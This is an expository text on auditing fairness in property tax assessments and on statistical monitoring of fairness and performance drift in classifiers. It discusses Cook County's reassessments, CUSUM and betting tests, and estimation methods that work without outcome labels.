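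The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new values, Chicago's slope would have changed as the suburbs' did. If cheap homes had gained value relative to expensive ones by more in Chicago than in the suburbs, the estimate would wrongly attribute that difference to the model. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The slopes moved roughly in parallel before 2021, and Chicago's then jumped in the first quarter of the new values, whereas appreciation would have changed it gradually. An effect of 0.157 also remained when Liu allowed prices to move differently in each neighbourhood.

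A simpler check, which needs no comparison area, is to calculate the slope twice for the homes that sold in the reassessment year, once with the old values and once with the new ones. The sale prices are the same both times, so any difference must come from the assessor's values.

| | Chicago 2021 | North 2022 | South 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on that year's sales, old values | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.39 |
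| Slope on the same sales, new values | −0.20 | −0.21 | −0.43 |
| Difference-in-differences effect (standard error, by township) | 0.216 (0.037) | 0.042 (0.029) | 0.007 (0.033) |
| Mean absolute error when new: previous and current reassessment | 40.0%, 28.0% | 17.1%, 15.9% | 26.7%, 26.7% |
| Mean absolute error on that year's sales: old and new values | 35.3%, 27.9% | 30.5%, 15.9% | 36.4%, 26.6% |

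### What the reform achieved in Chicago

The effect of 0.216, an average over two years, removed about half of Chicago's slope of −0.43. For the two homes above, it lowered the assessment of the $200,000 home relative to the $543,000 one by

1 − e^(−0.216) = 19.4%

or about $39,000. At Chicago's 2022 effective tax rate of 1.69%, the owner would save about $660 a year. This assumes that the whole adjustment came from lowering the cheaper home's value. If the county partly raised the expensive home's value instead, the saving would be smaller.

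The gain remained after appeals, even though owners of expensive homes appeal more often and win larger reductions. Liu again found an effect of 0.216 on the values that resulted from both stages of appeal. But the price slope compares homes only with other homes, so a monitor of it would miss shifts between homes and commercial property. According to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Chicago Reassessment Report 2024* (2025), the appeals board cut commercial values by 17% in 2024 and home values by 1%, which raised homeowners' share of the city's assessed value from 49% to 54%.

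The results for race are harder to interpret. In 2020 the county valued a home in an entirely Black or Hispanic neighbourhood of Chicago about 34% lower than an equally priced home in an all-white one, probably because it relied on coarse neighbourhood averages. The reform is estimated to have reduced this difference to about 25%. Assessments therefore depended less on a neighbourhood's racial composition, but homes in minority neighbourhoods were valued higher relative to equally priced homes in white ones, which disadvantaged their owners. Many of these owners still gained overall because their homes are cheap. The estimate for race is also less certain than the one for price, and similar changes appeared in suburban reassessments.

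Liu attributes Chicago's gain in fairness to more accurate valuations. The error in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods fell from 86% in 2018 to 44% in 2021, while it hardly changed in the most expensive fifth. The North had less error to correct because its valuations had been fairly accurate when new.

However, the last row of the table shows that accuracy can improve while fairness barely changes. Replacing the North's old values halved the error on the 2022 sales, a bigger improvement than Chicago's, but hardly changed the slope. An assessor who monitored only the error would have judged the reform most successful in the North. The boom had left the old values too low for cheap and expensive homes alike, so raising them all improved accuracy without changing who paid too much.

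### The South: a market that moved first

In 2017 the South was about as unfair to owners of cheap homes as Chicago, with a slope of −0.46. By 2020, while the 2017 values were still in force, the slope had risen to −0.38. A reassessment that year, under an earlier version of Kaegi's system, raised it by only about 0.02. The 2023 reassessment had no detectable effect.

Liu's first explanation is that price changes had already removed one kind of bias, the over-assessment of cheap neighbourhoods relative to expensive ones. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of the South's neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Liu isolated this bias by calculating a slope from neighbourhood averages, which is negative when cheap neighbourhoods are relatively over-assessed. The slope moved from −0.23 in 2017 to −0.05 in 2020 and was +0.05 when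 the new model arrived, so the model had no bias of this kind left to remove. The model's own values gave a slope of −0.08.

The second explanation is that the model valued each neighbourhood at about the level prices had already reached. In the South, prices had been rising fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, but their growth fell from 19% in 2022 to 4% in 2023, below the 6% in the most expensive ones, so the new values there were too high relative to the rest. In Chicago, prices in cheap neighbourhoods kept rising faster after 2021, and the model under-assessed them. Part of Chicago's improvement therefore came from errors that happened to favour owners of cheap homes.

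The areas may also have differed because the county did not use quite the same system in both. In 2021 only, it divided each township's homes into fifths by predicted value and shifted each fifth towards the prices of its recent sales. This step flattens the price slope by design, and the county never used it in the suburbs. Chicago's slope was −0.44 in 2018, −0.20 in 2021 and −0.29 in 2024, when the reassessment omitted the step. About two thirds of the gain therefore remained without the step, but how much the step contributed in 2021 is unknown.

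It is also unclear why the South's error stayed at 26.7%, though part of the reason is that sales shifted towards cheaper neighbourhoods. The 2023 values were 0.7 to 2.3 points more accurate than the 2020 values in every fifth of neighbourhoods, but the cheapest fifth, where errors are largest, grew from 21% to 28% of sales.

To examine the rest, Liu built two models from the assessor's archived data, one with boosted trees and one with a simpler regression. The boosted-tree model did about as well or slightly better from 2019 to 2022, while the price trend continued. In 2023 its error was 0.7 points higher than the regression's, which fits the idea that a flexible model follows a trend more closely and loses more accuracy when the trend ends. But neither was the county's actual model, and the disadvantage disappeared when Liu had the models predict prices on the day of sale instead of on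 1 January. The experiment therefore supports the explanation but does not identify the cause.

### Many sales, three areas

The sample contains 176,567 sales, but the county has only three areas and introduced the model in them one at a time. Anything else that happened to Chicago in 2021 affected all its sales together, so adding sales does not increase the number of independent tests of the reform.

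The p-value, the probability of an effect at least this large if the reform had done nothing, depends heavily on how the analyst handles this. It is below 0.01 if the 38 townships count as independent. Liu prefers a bootstrap that treats each of the three areas as a unit, which gives 0.03 when the model also accounts for neighbourhood race and 0.08 when it does not. A third method reassigns the reform to each area in turn and calculates how often the effect is as large as Chicago's. Chicago's is the largest of the three, but with only three possible assignments the p-value cannot be lower than 0.33. For the difference between Chicago and the South, the p-value is likewise below 0.01 by township but 0.11 by area.

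The size and timing of the jump in Chicago and the check on identical sales make a real effect likely. The drift in the South is less certain. Liu gives no standard error for the change from −0.46 to −0.38, but each slope has a standard error of about 0.06. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.08, as large as the drift. The change in the slope between neighbourhoods, from −0.23 to −0.05, is better established.

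### Should audits follow the market?

Liu criticises laws that require audits on fixed dates or when the system changes, and argues that audits "should run on the market's clock". An assessor could calculate ratios from sales records at any time and order a full audit when the ratios for cheap and expensive homes diverge. Liu has not tested whether this works better than a fixed schedule, but the paper's figures for six reassessment cycles allow a rough test.

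| Values in force | Slope when new | Slope of the same values three years later | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, from 2017 | −0.46 | −0.38 | +0.08 |
| Chicago, from 2018 | −0.44 | −0.39 | +0.05 |
| North, from 2019 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| South, from 2020 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.03 |
| Chicago, from 2021 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.06 |
| North, from 2022 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The North provides the best argument for the proposal. The slope of its 2022 values worsened from −0.21 to −0.30 before the new values came out in 2025, and owners were still paying bills based on the 2022 values that year. An auditor who checked only the new values in 2022 and 2025 would have found slopes of −0.21 and −0.19 and concluded that nothing had happened.

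The choice of trigger matters, though. Liu writes that relative price movements alone can predict the direction of drift. An alarm based on them would have given its strongest signal in the South in 2021 and 2022, when prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods grew 15 and then 10 percentage points faster than in the most expensive ones. By Liu's reasoning the slope should have improved, but it got slightly worse. The same happened in Chicago after 2021, and both changes are small enough to be chance. In the South, the slope between neighbourhoods did rise as predicted, from −0.02 to +0.05, which left cheap neighbourhoods slightly under-assessed relative to expensive ones. But the slope among homes within the same neighbourhood steepened from −0.67 to −0.74, and neighbourhood price indices cannot detect that change.

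Monitoring the price slope avoids this problem. If the county had ordered an audit whenever the slope fell 0.05 below its level at the last reassessment, the rule would have flagged the declines in Chicago after 2021 and in the North after 2022, and raised no other alarm by the end of the six cycles. But a slope estimated from a year of Chicago sales has a standard error of about 0.05, so the Chicago alarm could easily have been false. The North's slope is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.02. A single quarter has fewer sales, which roughly doubles the standard error, so quarterly checks would detect a decline sooner but raise more false alarms.

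Someone would also have to set the limit and keep to it. Kaegi adopted his uniformity standards as assessor, but he lost the Democratic primary in March 2026 to Patrick Hynes, a former employee who had left in frustration with his leadership, as Quig (2026) reports in *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows ‘stability,’ detente with appeals board*.

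## Statistical alarms for fairness measures

A fairness gap measured on a sample moves from month to month even when the model treats both groups as before. Quarterly checks of Cook County's price slope would reveal a decline sooner than yearly ones, but would also raise more false alarms. Statisticians have several methods for handling this trade-off. Some detect any change in the gap, others detect any gap at all, and others detect only a gap above a declared tolerance, which is the largest gap that the declared goal allows.

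### Twelve tests a year

When nothing is wrong, a test at the 5% level still raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If a hospital tests a fair model every month on new patients, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^12 = 46%

With weekly tests it is 93%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests. Twelve tests at a level of 0.42% each have at most a 5% chance of producing any false alarm. Each test is less sensitive, however, because it now needs a gap of about 2.9 standard errors instead of 2.0 to raise an alarm. The hospital must also know in advance how many tests it will run, but monitoring usually has no planned end. It could instead halve the level each time, using 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, which keeps the total below 5% however long the monitoring lasts. But the monitor would then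 become less sensitive as the model aged, and by the twelfth month a test would need a gap of about 4.4 standard errors.

### CUSUM

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method from industrial quality control, adds up small excesses instead of judging each period alone. The running score S starts at zero, and in each period t it becomes

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + gap_t − k)

where k is the tolerance. The monitor raises an alert when S exceeds a limit h. Because the score never goes below zero, a good year does not build up credit that could hide a later decline.

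With k = 0.11 and h = 0.1, a gap that stays at 0.14 adds 0.03 to the score each period. The score goes 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, and the alert comes in the fourth period. A constant gap of 0.22 triggers the alert in the first period, and one of 0.12 triggers it in the eleventh. A gap that stays at or below 0.11 never triggers it.

The rate of false alarms depends on how noisy the measured gap is as well as on the two settings. If a fair model selects 30% of each group, the true gap is zero. With 100 people per group in each period, CUSUM with these settings would, by a rough calculation, raise a false alarm about once in several hundred periods. With 25 people per group, the first false alarm would come after about seven periods on average. In samples of 25, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10, because a difference in either direction counts as a gap. The limit therefore has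 to suit the smallest group.

### CUSUM on 21 models with simulated drift

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested CUSUM with these settings. The tolerance of 0.11 adds a slack of 0.01 to a research convention that treats gaps in selection rates below 0.1 as acceptable. Narla trained standard models in eight domains, including reoffending, income, bar exams, loans and health care. A tool called ThresholdOptimizer then gave each group its own decision threshold to bring the selection rates closer together. This produced 21 model-domain pairs.

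Narla simulated the drift by moving each model's post-correction gap linearly 60% of the way back to its pre-correction value. CUSUM ran from the start of the simulated deployment.

| When CUSUM raised an alert | Pairs | Which models | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two steps of deployment | 9 | All reoffending and income models, one health model, two school models | The correction had never brought the gap below 0.1 |
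| Seven or eight steps into the shift | 5 | All bar exam models | The gap met the convention at first and then grew |
| Never | 7 | All consumer and farm loan models, two health models, one school model | The gap stayed small, or exceeded the tolerance too briefly |

The nine early alerts flagged departures that occurred without drift. A monitor that compared each model only with its own results at launch would have missed all nine. An auditor might even have recorded some of these models as successes, such as an income model whose gap the correction had cut from 0.290 to 0.193.

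Narla made each relapse a fixed share of that model's correction, so the results show how CUSUM behaves but not which domains are prone to drift. A model with a small original gap could not relapse far. In both farm loan models, the correction had widened the gap, so the simulated shift back towards the original value narrowed it. All five alerts during the shift came from one law school dataset, which Narla used for two of the eight domains.

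CUSUM can raise an alert late because it waits for evidence to accumulate. One school model's gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, above the conventional limit, but the simulation ended before CUSUM raised an alert. If the gap had stayed at that level, the alert would have come within about five more periods.

Very small groups caused some of the early alerts. Narla measured the gap between the most and least favoured groups without a minimum group size. The reoffending test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the selection rate of a group of one can only be 0% or 100%. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 records, the gap in one income model dropped from 0.373 to 0.078, which would trigger no early alert. In another it dropped from 0.348 to 0.114, which exceeds the tolerance by so little that CUSUM would need about 25 periods to raise an alert.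 Leaving out small groups makes the measurement more reliable, but then nobody monitors how the model treats the people in them. Pooling data from several periods would keep these groups in the measurement but would delay the alarm.

Two more early alerts resulted from how Narla had fitted the thresholds. ThresholdOptimizer chose them on the same records used to train the models, which works badly for random forests because they fit their training records almost perfectly. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the random forests' gaps dropped from 0.253 to 0.037 in the health data and from 0.363 to 0.007 in the school data.

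The absence of an alarm does not prove that a model is good either. In one consumer loan model, the correction equalised the income groups by raising the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in every group, although only 20% defaulted. As with the pneumonia model in the veterans' hospitals, a gap between groups can close because predictions get worse, and an alarm that tracks only the gap cannot detect this.

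### Betting against a fair model

CUSUM needs tuning before anyone can say how often it will raise a false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that has a guaranteed error rate however often the auditor looks at the results. An imaginary auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is unfair. Each round compares the decision on one person from group a with the decision on one person from group b, where 1 means selected and 0 means not selected. Her wealth K then changes to

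K_t = K_(t−1) × [1 + λ_t × (decision for a − decision for b)]

She chooses the stake λ_t before seeing the two decisions. With a stake of 0.3, her wealth grows by 30% if the model selects only the person from group a, shrinks by 30% if it selects only the person from group b, and otherwise stays the same. With a negative stake, she bets that the model favours group b. She uses an algorithm that starts the stake at zero, then adjusts it based on earlier results, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5.

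If the model selects both groups at the same rate, gains and losses cancel out on average, and no choice of stakes can change that. Ville's inequality then limits how often she can get rich by luck:

P(K_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For an error rate α of 5%, the limit 1/α is 20. Suppose the auditor plans to stop as soon as her wealth reaches 20, and let p be the probability that it does. Her expected wealth is then at least 20p. In a fair game, her expected wealth cannot exceed the 1 she started with, so p is at most 1/20, or 5%, the chosen error rate.

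The inequality holds for the whole game, however long it runs. Unlike with an ordinary test, she can therefore check her wealth after every decision, stop as soon as it reaches 20, or continue past the planned end because she has found more money for the audit, and the chance of wrongly accusing a fair model is still at most 5%.

For the invented bank that selects 40% of experienced workers and 26% of young ones, the auditor's wealth would reach 20 after roughly 140 pairs if she used the best constant stake, about 0.31. In practice she would need more pairs, because she has to learn the stake as she goes.

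Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. Permutation tests with no correction for repetition occasionally detected unfairness sooner, but only with very high false alarm rates. Those that halved the significance level with each test were usually slower than betting. In another experiment, the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test stayed within its error limit, but the permutation tests that halved their level sometimes exceeded theirs, because permutation tests assume that the order of the data does not matter.

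The method is less suited to temporary problems. If a gap opens and later closes, the auditor's wealth may never reach 20. Her wealth can also shrink while the model is fair, and she then has to win it back, whereas a CUSUM score cannot fall below zero. Even so, Chugg and colleagues prove that detection after a lasting change is as fast as it would be from a fresh start, up to a constant factor.

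They also offer an extra step for an auditor whose budget runs out before her wealth reaches 20. She draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and declares the model unfair if her wealth is at least 20 × U. This makes the test more sensitive without raising the error rate, but she can do it only once. It would also be hard to defend in a legal dispute, because two auditors with identical data could reach opposite verdicts.

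### A running estimate with error bounds

The betting test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes monitors that estimate the gap after every decision, with an interval around the estimate. It models the system as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In the lending example, the process moves from "applicant from group A with credit score 3" to "loan granted" or "loan refused", and then to the next applicant. The probabilities are unknown but assumed to stay constant.

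Because the method assumes that the system does not change, its estimate responds slowly to fairness drift. If the gap is zero for nine months and 14 points for the next three, with the same number of applicants each month, the estimate at the end of the year will be about 3.5 points.

The intervals come in two kinds. A pointwise bound promises that at any one chosen time, the interval contains the true value with probability 1 − δ. A uniform bound promises that with probability 1 − δ the interval contains the true value at every time, now and in future. For a gap between two selection rates, after t pairs of decisions, the pointwise interval extends either side of the estimate by

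√( (2/t) × ln(2/δ) )

To get a uniform bound, one can divide the error probability δ among all future times, giving time t a share of 6δ/(π²t²). The shares add up to δ, and the interval becomes

√( (2/t) × ln(π²t²/(3δ)) )

After 1,000 pairs, the 95% pointwise interval is the estimate plus or minus 8.6 points, and the 95% uniform interval is the estimate plus or minus 19 points. Henzinger and colleagues also use a more refined uniform bound, which gains an advantage as the monitor runs longer.

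The difference matters because people check a monitor repeatedly. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that scores +1 or −1 on each toss. At any given time, the pointwise interval around the average score contains the true value of zero with at least 95% probability. But if someone watches forever, the interval is certain to exclude zero at some point. The twelve monthly tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. An operator who publishes one yearly figure can use the pointwise bound, but one who will act as soon as the interval rises above the tolerance needs the uniform bound.

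The method also handles systems in which some states are hidden, such as lending by a bank that does not disclose credit scores, but then it needs far more data. The monitor must be given an upper limit on the chain's mixing time, roughly the number of steps before its starting point stops mattering. In the lending experiment that limit was about 170,000 steps. After some 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. Each update takes only 47 microseconds on average, but narrowing the error to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations, and no bank has that many applicants.

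### The distance between the gap and the tolerance

A betting test can also use a declared tolerance ε. The auditor splits her money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts ε from the difference in each round:

1 + λ_t × (decision for a − decision for b − ε)

The other game swaps a and b. With positive stakes, she now loses money on average in both games unless the gap exceeds ε. Since she has two chances to win by luck, the limit in each game rises to 2/α, or 40 for a 5% error rate.

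The tolerance makes the test much slower. At the bank with the 14-point gap, and again with the best constant stakes, about 140 pairs are enough to show that the gap is not zero. Showing that it exceeds five points takes about 400 pairs, and showing that it exceeds ten takes about 2,000. The number of pairs grows roughly with

1 / (gap − ε)²

so halving the distance between the gap and the tolerance about quadruples the data needed.

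Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found a similar pattern with a different test. After each query to the model, they compared how likely the data were under the best-fitting gap above five points and under the best-fitting gap of five points or less. They declared a violation once the data were 16 times as likely under the larger gap, and compliance once the data were 4.75 times as likely under the smaller one. An audit that reached neither threshold by 4,000 queries, or by the end of the records, was inconclusive. They ran each audit 20 times on models that predict income, comparing men and women.

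| Measure | True gap | Mean number of queries | Results of 20 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 20 violations |
| Selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 15 violations, 5 inconclusive |
| True positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 4 violations, 16 inconclusive |
| True positive rate | 0.9 points | 1,257 | 18 compliant, 2 false findings of violation |

The 7.5-point gap departs from the declared goal, but four out of five audits could not establish this. A simpler method, which used all 3,362 available records before deciding, was right every time. That comparison is unfair, though, because Pitsiorlas and colleagues had calculated the true gap from the same 3,362 records. The betting limits guarantee particular error rates, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim this for their stopping limits.

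Access to the model's internal scores sped up some audits. For the 9.2-point gap, the mean number of queries dropped from 2,349 to 708. But the audit then compared average scores rather than selection rates, and the scores did not consistently help audits of true positive rates.

The smaller group determines how quickly evidence arrives. In the betting test, the auditor can bet only after a new case arrives from each group, and if several have arrived from the larger group, she uses their average. A test for a gap in true positive rates uses only people whose true outcome is positive. Suppose the pneumonia model in the veterans' hospitals had caught 72% of the men who developed pneumonia and 58% of the women, and the hospitals had declared a tolerance of ten points. The test would need about 1,200 women with pneumonia to raise an alarm. The hospitals see fewer than 90 per quarter, so this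 would take more than three years.

This makes the burden of proof somewhat important. The betting test treats the model as compliant until the data show otherwise, so a faulty model can pass for years when the affected group is small. A regulator could instead require the operator to show that the gap is below the tolerance, but then even a perfectly fair model would fail for years if the group were small. Pitsiorlas and colleagues require evidence for a finding of either compliance or violation, which left most of their audits of the 7.5-point gap undecided. No choice of test can make up for missing data, so the declared goal should specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

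### Any change or a declared tolerance

With a tolerance of ten points and enough data, an alarm on any change in the gap, of the kind ADWIN raises for calibration errors, and an alarm on the tolerance give these results:

| Fairness gap | Alarm on any change | Alarm on the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 2 points | No | No |
| Rises from 2 to 8 points | Yes | No |
| Rises from 8 to 14 points | Yes | Yes |
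| Steady at 14 points | No | Yes |
| Falls from 14 to 8 points | Yes, unless it ignores improvements | Yes, until the gap falls below 10 |

The rise from 2 to 8 points breaks no promise, but the operator would probably want to know about it before the gap reached 10. An alarm on any change is useful for this, and investigating is a sensible response. But such an alarm becomes a nuisance when there is a lot of data. With 500,000 people in each group and selection rates near 30%, a difference of 0.2 points is statistically significant, but few organisations would want to act on it. Setting a tolerance prevents alarms for such small differences, but somebody has to justify its size.

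Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Still Fair?*, provide evidence against monitoring only the inputs and checking fairness whenever they drift. They studied covariate drift, which is data drift without concept drift, in seven algorithms designed to produce fair models and four ordinary ones, using five datasets and ten fairness measures. In several cases, drift seriously worsened the fairness of models that the special algorithms had produced, so a correction made before release cannot be relied on to last when the data change. They also found that the size and direction of the drift did not correlate with those of the resulting unfairness. A small shift in the inputs may open a fairness gap when a large one does not, so an operator who waits for a large shift before measuring the gap may check at the wrong times.

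An alarm also does not determine what to do next. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues constructed an artificial loan dataset of 2,000 records in which age and income were at first unrelated and only income affected whether an applicant should get a loan. They then changed the data so that people with higher incomes tended to be younger, and so that greater age itself counted against an applicant. The original model, which practically ignored age, lost both accuracy and fairness. Retraining it for either one made the other worse. The version retrained for accuracy directly penalised older applicants, giving age a large negative weight because age now helped to predict the outcome.

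## Monitoring without outcomes or group records

An alarm on a gap in error rates between groups needs the true outcome of each case and each person's group. Many operators lack one or both. They must wait three years to check a prediction about the next three years, and some organisations are not allowed to ask people their race, or choose not to. Statisticians have developed substitutes for both kinds of record, but each relies on an assumption that is hard to check without the missing records.

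### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each prediction, which estimates the probability that the prediction is right. If the scores are calibrated, their average estimates the model's accuracy. For 100 cases with a score of 0.9 each,

estimated accuracy = (100 × 0.9) / 100 = 90%

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this estimate is right on average and gets more precise as cases accumulate, if the scores are calibrated on the current data. It also derives an interval for the estimate, which in this example runs from about 84% to 95%.

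Error rates can be estimated in a similar way. If a model flags a patient with a predicted risk of 70%, that patient counts as 0.7 of a true positive and 0.3 of a false positive. Adding up these fractions over all patients gives estimated error counts. The monitoring library NannyML implements this method, called confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE).

The method can detect some losses of accuracy. In a simulation, Kivimäki and colleagues cut the share of high-confidence predictions from 90% to 80%. The model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%, and on average the estimate fell with it. But they generated the outcomes from the scores, which guaranteed that the scores were calibrated.

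Now suppose that concept drift lowers the true rate to 70% in the 100 cases while the inputs stay the same. The model still computes the same scores, so the estimate stays at 90% and the interval at 84% to 95%. The interval accounts for chance in individual cases, but not for scores that have become wrong.

Scores can also be wrong from the start. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) notes that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, often more so when some classes are rare, and recalibrates each class separately. But *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which applies the same averaging to safety classifiers, warns that a correction fitted to one period's outcomes may stop working when the data shift.

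### Adjusting for changed inputs

If only the mix of inputs has changed, past outcomes can still be used. Suppose a model was 95% accurate for patients under 65 and 75% accurate for older ones, with equal numbers of each, so that overall accuracy was 85%. If older patients now make up 80% of cases, the estimate becomes

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79%

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes the general version, importance weighting, which gives past records more weight if similar ones have become more common.

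Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) combine this with confidence scores in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*. They train a second classifier to tell old records from new ones and use its output to weight the old records. They then recalibrate the scores on the weighted records and average the corrected scores of the new cases. They prove that the error in estimated accuracy is no larger than the remaining calibration error. On US census data, across 959 combinations of dataset and model, their method estimated performance better than the alternatives they tested. They offer no guarantee under concept drift or for new cases unlike any in the old records.

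They also point out that a model can be well calibrated overall but biased for a minority group. Among the surgical patients with a predicted risk of 10%, the true risk was 10.3% for men and 7% for women. If the model predicts "no" for all of these patients, its estimated accuracy is 90% for both sexes and the estimated gap is zero, but its true accuracy is 89.7% for men and 93% for women. Estimating a fairness gap therefore requires calibration within each group, and checking that requires past outcomes and group records.

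### One set of records, two accuracies

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that records without outcomes cannot determine accuracy unless one assumes something about how the data changed. For example, an invented clinic classifies every patient with a fever as having flu. In winter, half of its patients had flu. Of those with flu, 90% had a fever, compared with 30% of the others, so the rule was right for 80% of patients. By spring, the share with a fever has dropped from 60% to 42%, and the clinic has no test results.

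One possible assumption is covariate shift, or data drift without concept drift. A patient with a fever still has a 75% chance of having flu, and one without a fever has an 87.5% chance of not having it. The rule's accuracy has risen slightly:

0.42 × 75% + 0.58 × 87.5% = 82%

The other is label shift, in which the outcome has become more or less common but the inputs that go with it are the same. Flu still causes fever in 90% of cases, and 30% of other patients still have one. A fever rate of 42% then implies that 20% of patients have flu, and accuracy has fallen:

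0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%

The spring records fit both assumptions equally well. If the clinic makes neither assumption, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. It would be 0% if no patient with a fever had flu and every other patient did. The clinic has to choose between the assumptions using what it knows about the cause of the change. The end of the flu season, for example, would suggest label shift.

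Methods such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimate the new base rate under label shift. If label shift also holds within each group, the gaps in error rates between groups stay the same as at launch, as Asiaee and Aryan's theorem implies. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes the looser assumption that the outcome and only a few of the inputs have shifted together. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends that operators state their assumption first, and collect outcomes if they cannot justify one.

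### FMMO: four signals at once

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, combine several signals that need no outcomes:

- a detector that compares new inputs with old ones
- the CBPE estimate of performance
- a ranking of the features that contribute most to the model's predictions, calculated with TreeSHAP, which divides each prediction among the features
- a ranking of the features in a simple decision tree that imitates the model

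FMMO calls for an audit if the inputs drift, estimated performance crosses a limit or a ranking changes by more than a chosen amount.

Zafar and colleagues tested it with random forests and boosted trees on five datasets: the COMPAS reoffending records (7,214 people), German credit applications (1,000), US crime figures by community (2,215), a US household spending survey (16,789) and synthetic data (25,000). They distorted the test inputs by adding random noise or by rescaling and shifting each feature. They also trained models on spending survey data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020, when COVID-19 had changed people's spending.

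TreeSHAP sometimes missed serious drops in performance. On the synthetic data, noise cut the random forest's AUC from 0.947 to 0.846, but the five most important features and their order stayed the same. TreeSHAP describes how a model uses its inputs, and the model had not changed.

In the fairness experiment, Zafar and colleagues distorted age and race in the COMPAS data and measured errors in two groups, which they identify only as "protected" and "privileged".

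| Shift | Group | False positive rate, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Protected | 37.8%, 44.5% | 63.9%, 63.1% |
| Small | Privileged | 10.2%, 13.2% | 68.0%, 67.7% |
| Large | Protected | 37.8%, 70.4% | 63.9%, 59.8% |
| Large | Privileged | 10.2%, 36.2% | 68.0%, 63.6% |

The large shift widened the gap in false positive rates from 27.7 to 34.2 points. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the shift, so an auditor who checked only whether those explanations were stable would have found nothing wrong. Age did drop out of the imitation tree's top five.

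Zafar and colleagues conclude that the model had drifted into discrimination, but that conclusion depends on the measure used. The protected group's false positive rate fell from 3.7 to 1.9 times the privileged group's, and the accuracy gap hardly changed. With a tolerance of ten points, the model would also have missed its goal before any drift.

FMMO does not measure these error rates, which Zafar and colleagues calculated afterwards from known outcomes. An FMMO alert would show that something had changed but not which group it had harmed. Counting flags would have helped. Accuracy fell by only about four points while false positives rose sharply, so the model must also have flagged many more people who did reoffend. The share of people flagged must therefore have risen steeply in both groups, and an operator can see that without knowing outcomes.

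Zafar and colleagues call these distortions covariate drift, but noise in the records breaks the covariate shift assumption. If a data error changes a 20-year-old's recorded age to 50, that person's risk of reoffending stays the same, so a recorded age of 50 no longer indicates the same risk as before. CBPE scores calibrated on clean records can then be wrong.

All 22 runs triggered an alert, including one in which the AUC fell only from 0.8700 to 0.8699. Every run involved a shift, so the experiments don't measure how often FMMO would raise a false alarm, a risk Zafar and colleagues acknowledge. The imitation tree is a particular concern because they retrained it on the new data, and small differences between samples can reorder a tree's features even without drift.

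### FairCanary and the comparison of predictions

An older system compares the groups' predictions directly. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, sort each group's predictions from lowest to highest and cut them into bins of equal size, such as the lowest tenth and the next tenth. For each bin they calculate

difference = average prediction in group 1 − average prediction in group 2

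This requires group records but no outcomes.

They tested it on an invented model that predicts salaries for 20,000 synthetic job seekers a day. On the second day, a simulated data error removed every woman's postgraduate degree, which lowered the prediction by $20,000 for each woman who had one. With a single bin, the difference between women and men went from $156 to −$8,677, then returned to its usual range on the third day. Only a fifth of the job seekers were supposed to have such a degree, so the average prediction for women should have fallen by about $4,000. The reported change is roughly twice that.

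Measures based on a cut-off mostly missed the error. The share of women with predictions above $100,000 was 8.3 percentage points lower than the share of men, but the ratio of the shares was 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The ratio failed the rule only at a cut-off of $200,000, where it was 0.66.

But a difference in predictions is not always unfair. The invented bank, for example, had unequal selection rates but equal error rates. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure alongside measures that require outcome data.

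A model can also treat groups differently even when its predictions for them are equal. It might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out. In Ferrara's test for this, a second classifier predicts people's group from the explanations of the model's predictions. If it does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently. This test compares explanations between groups, while FMMO compares them over time.

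### Without group records

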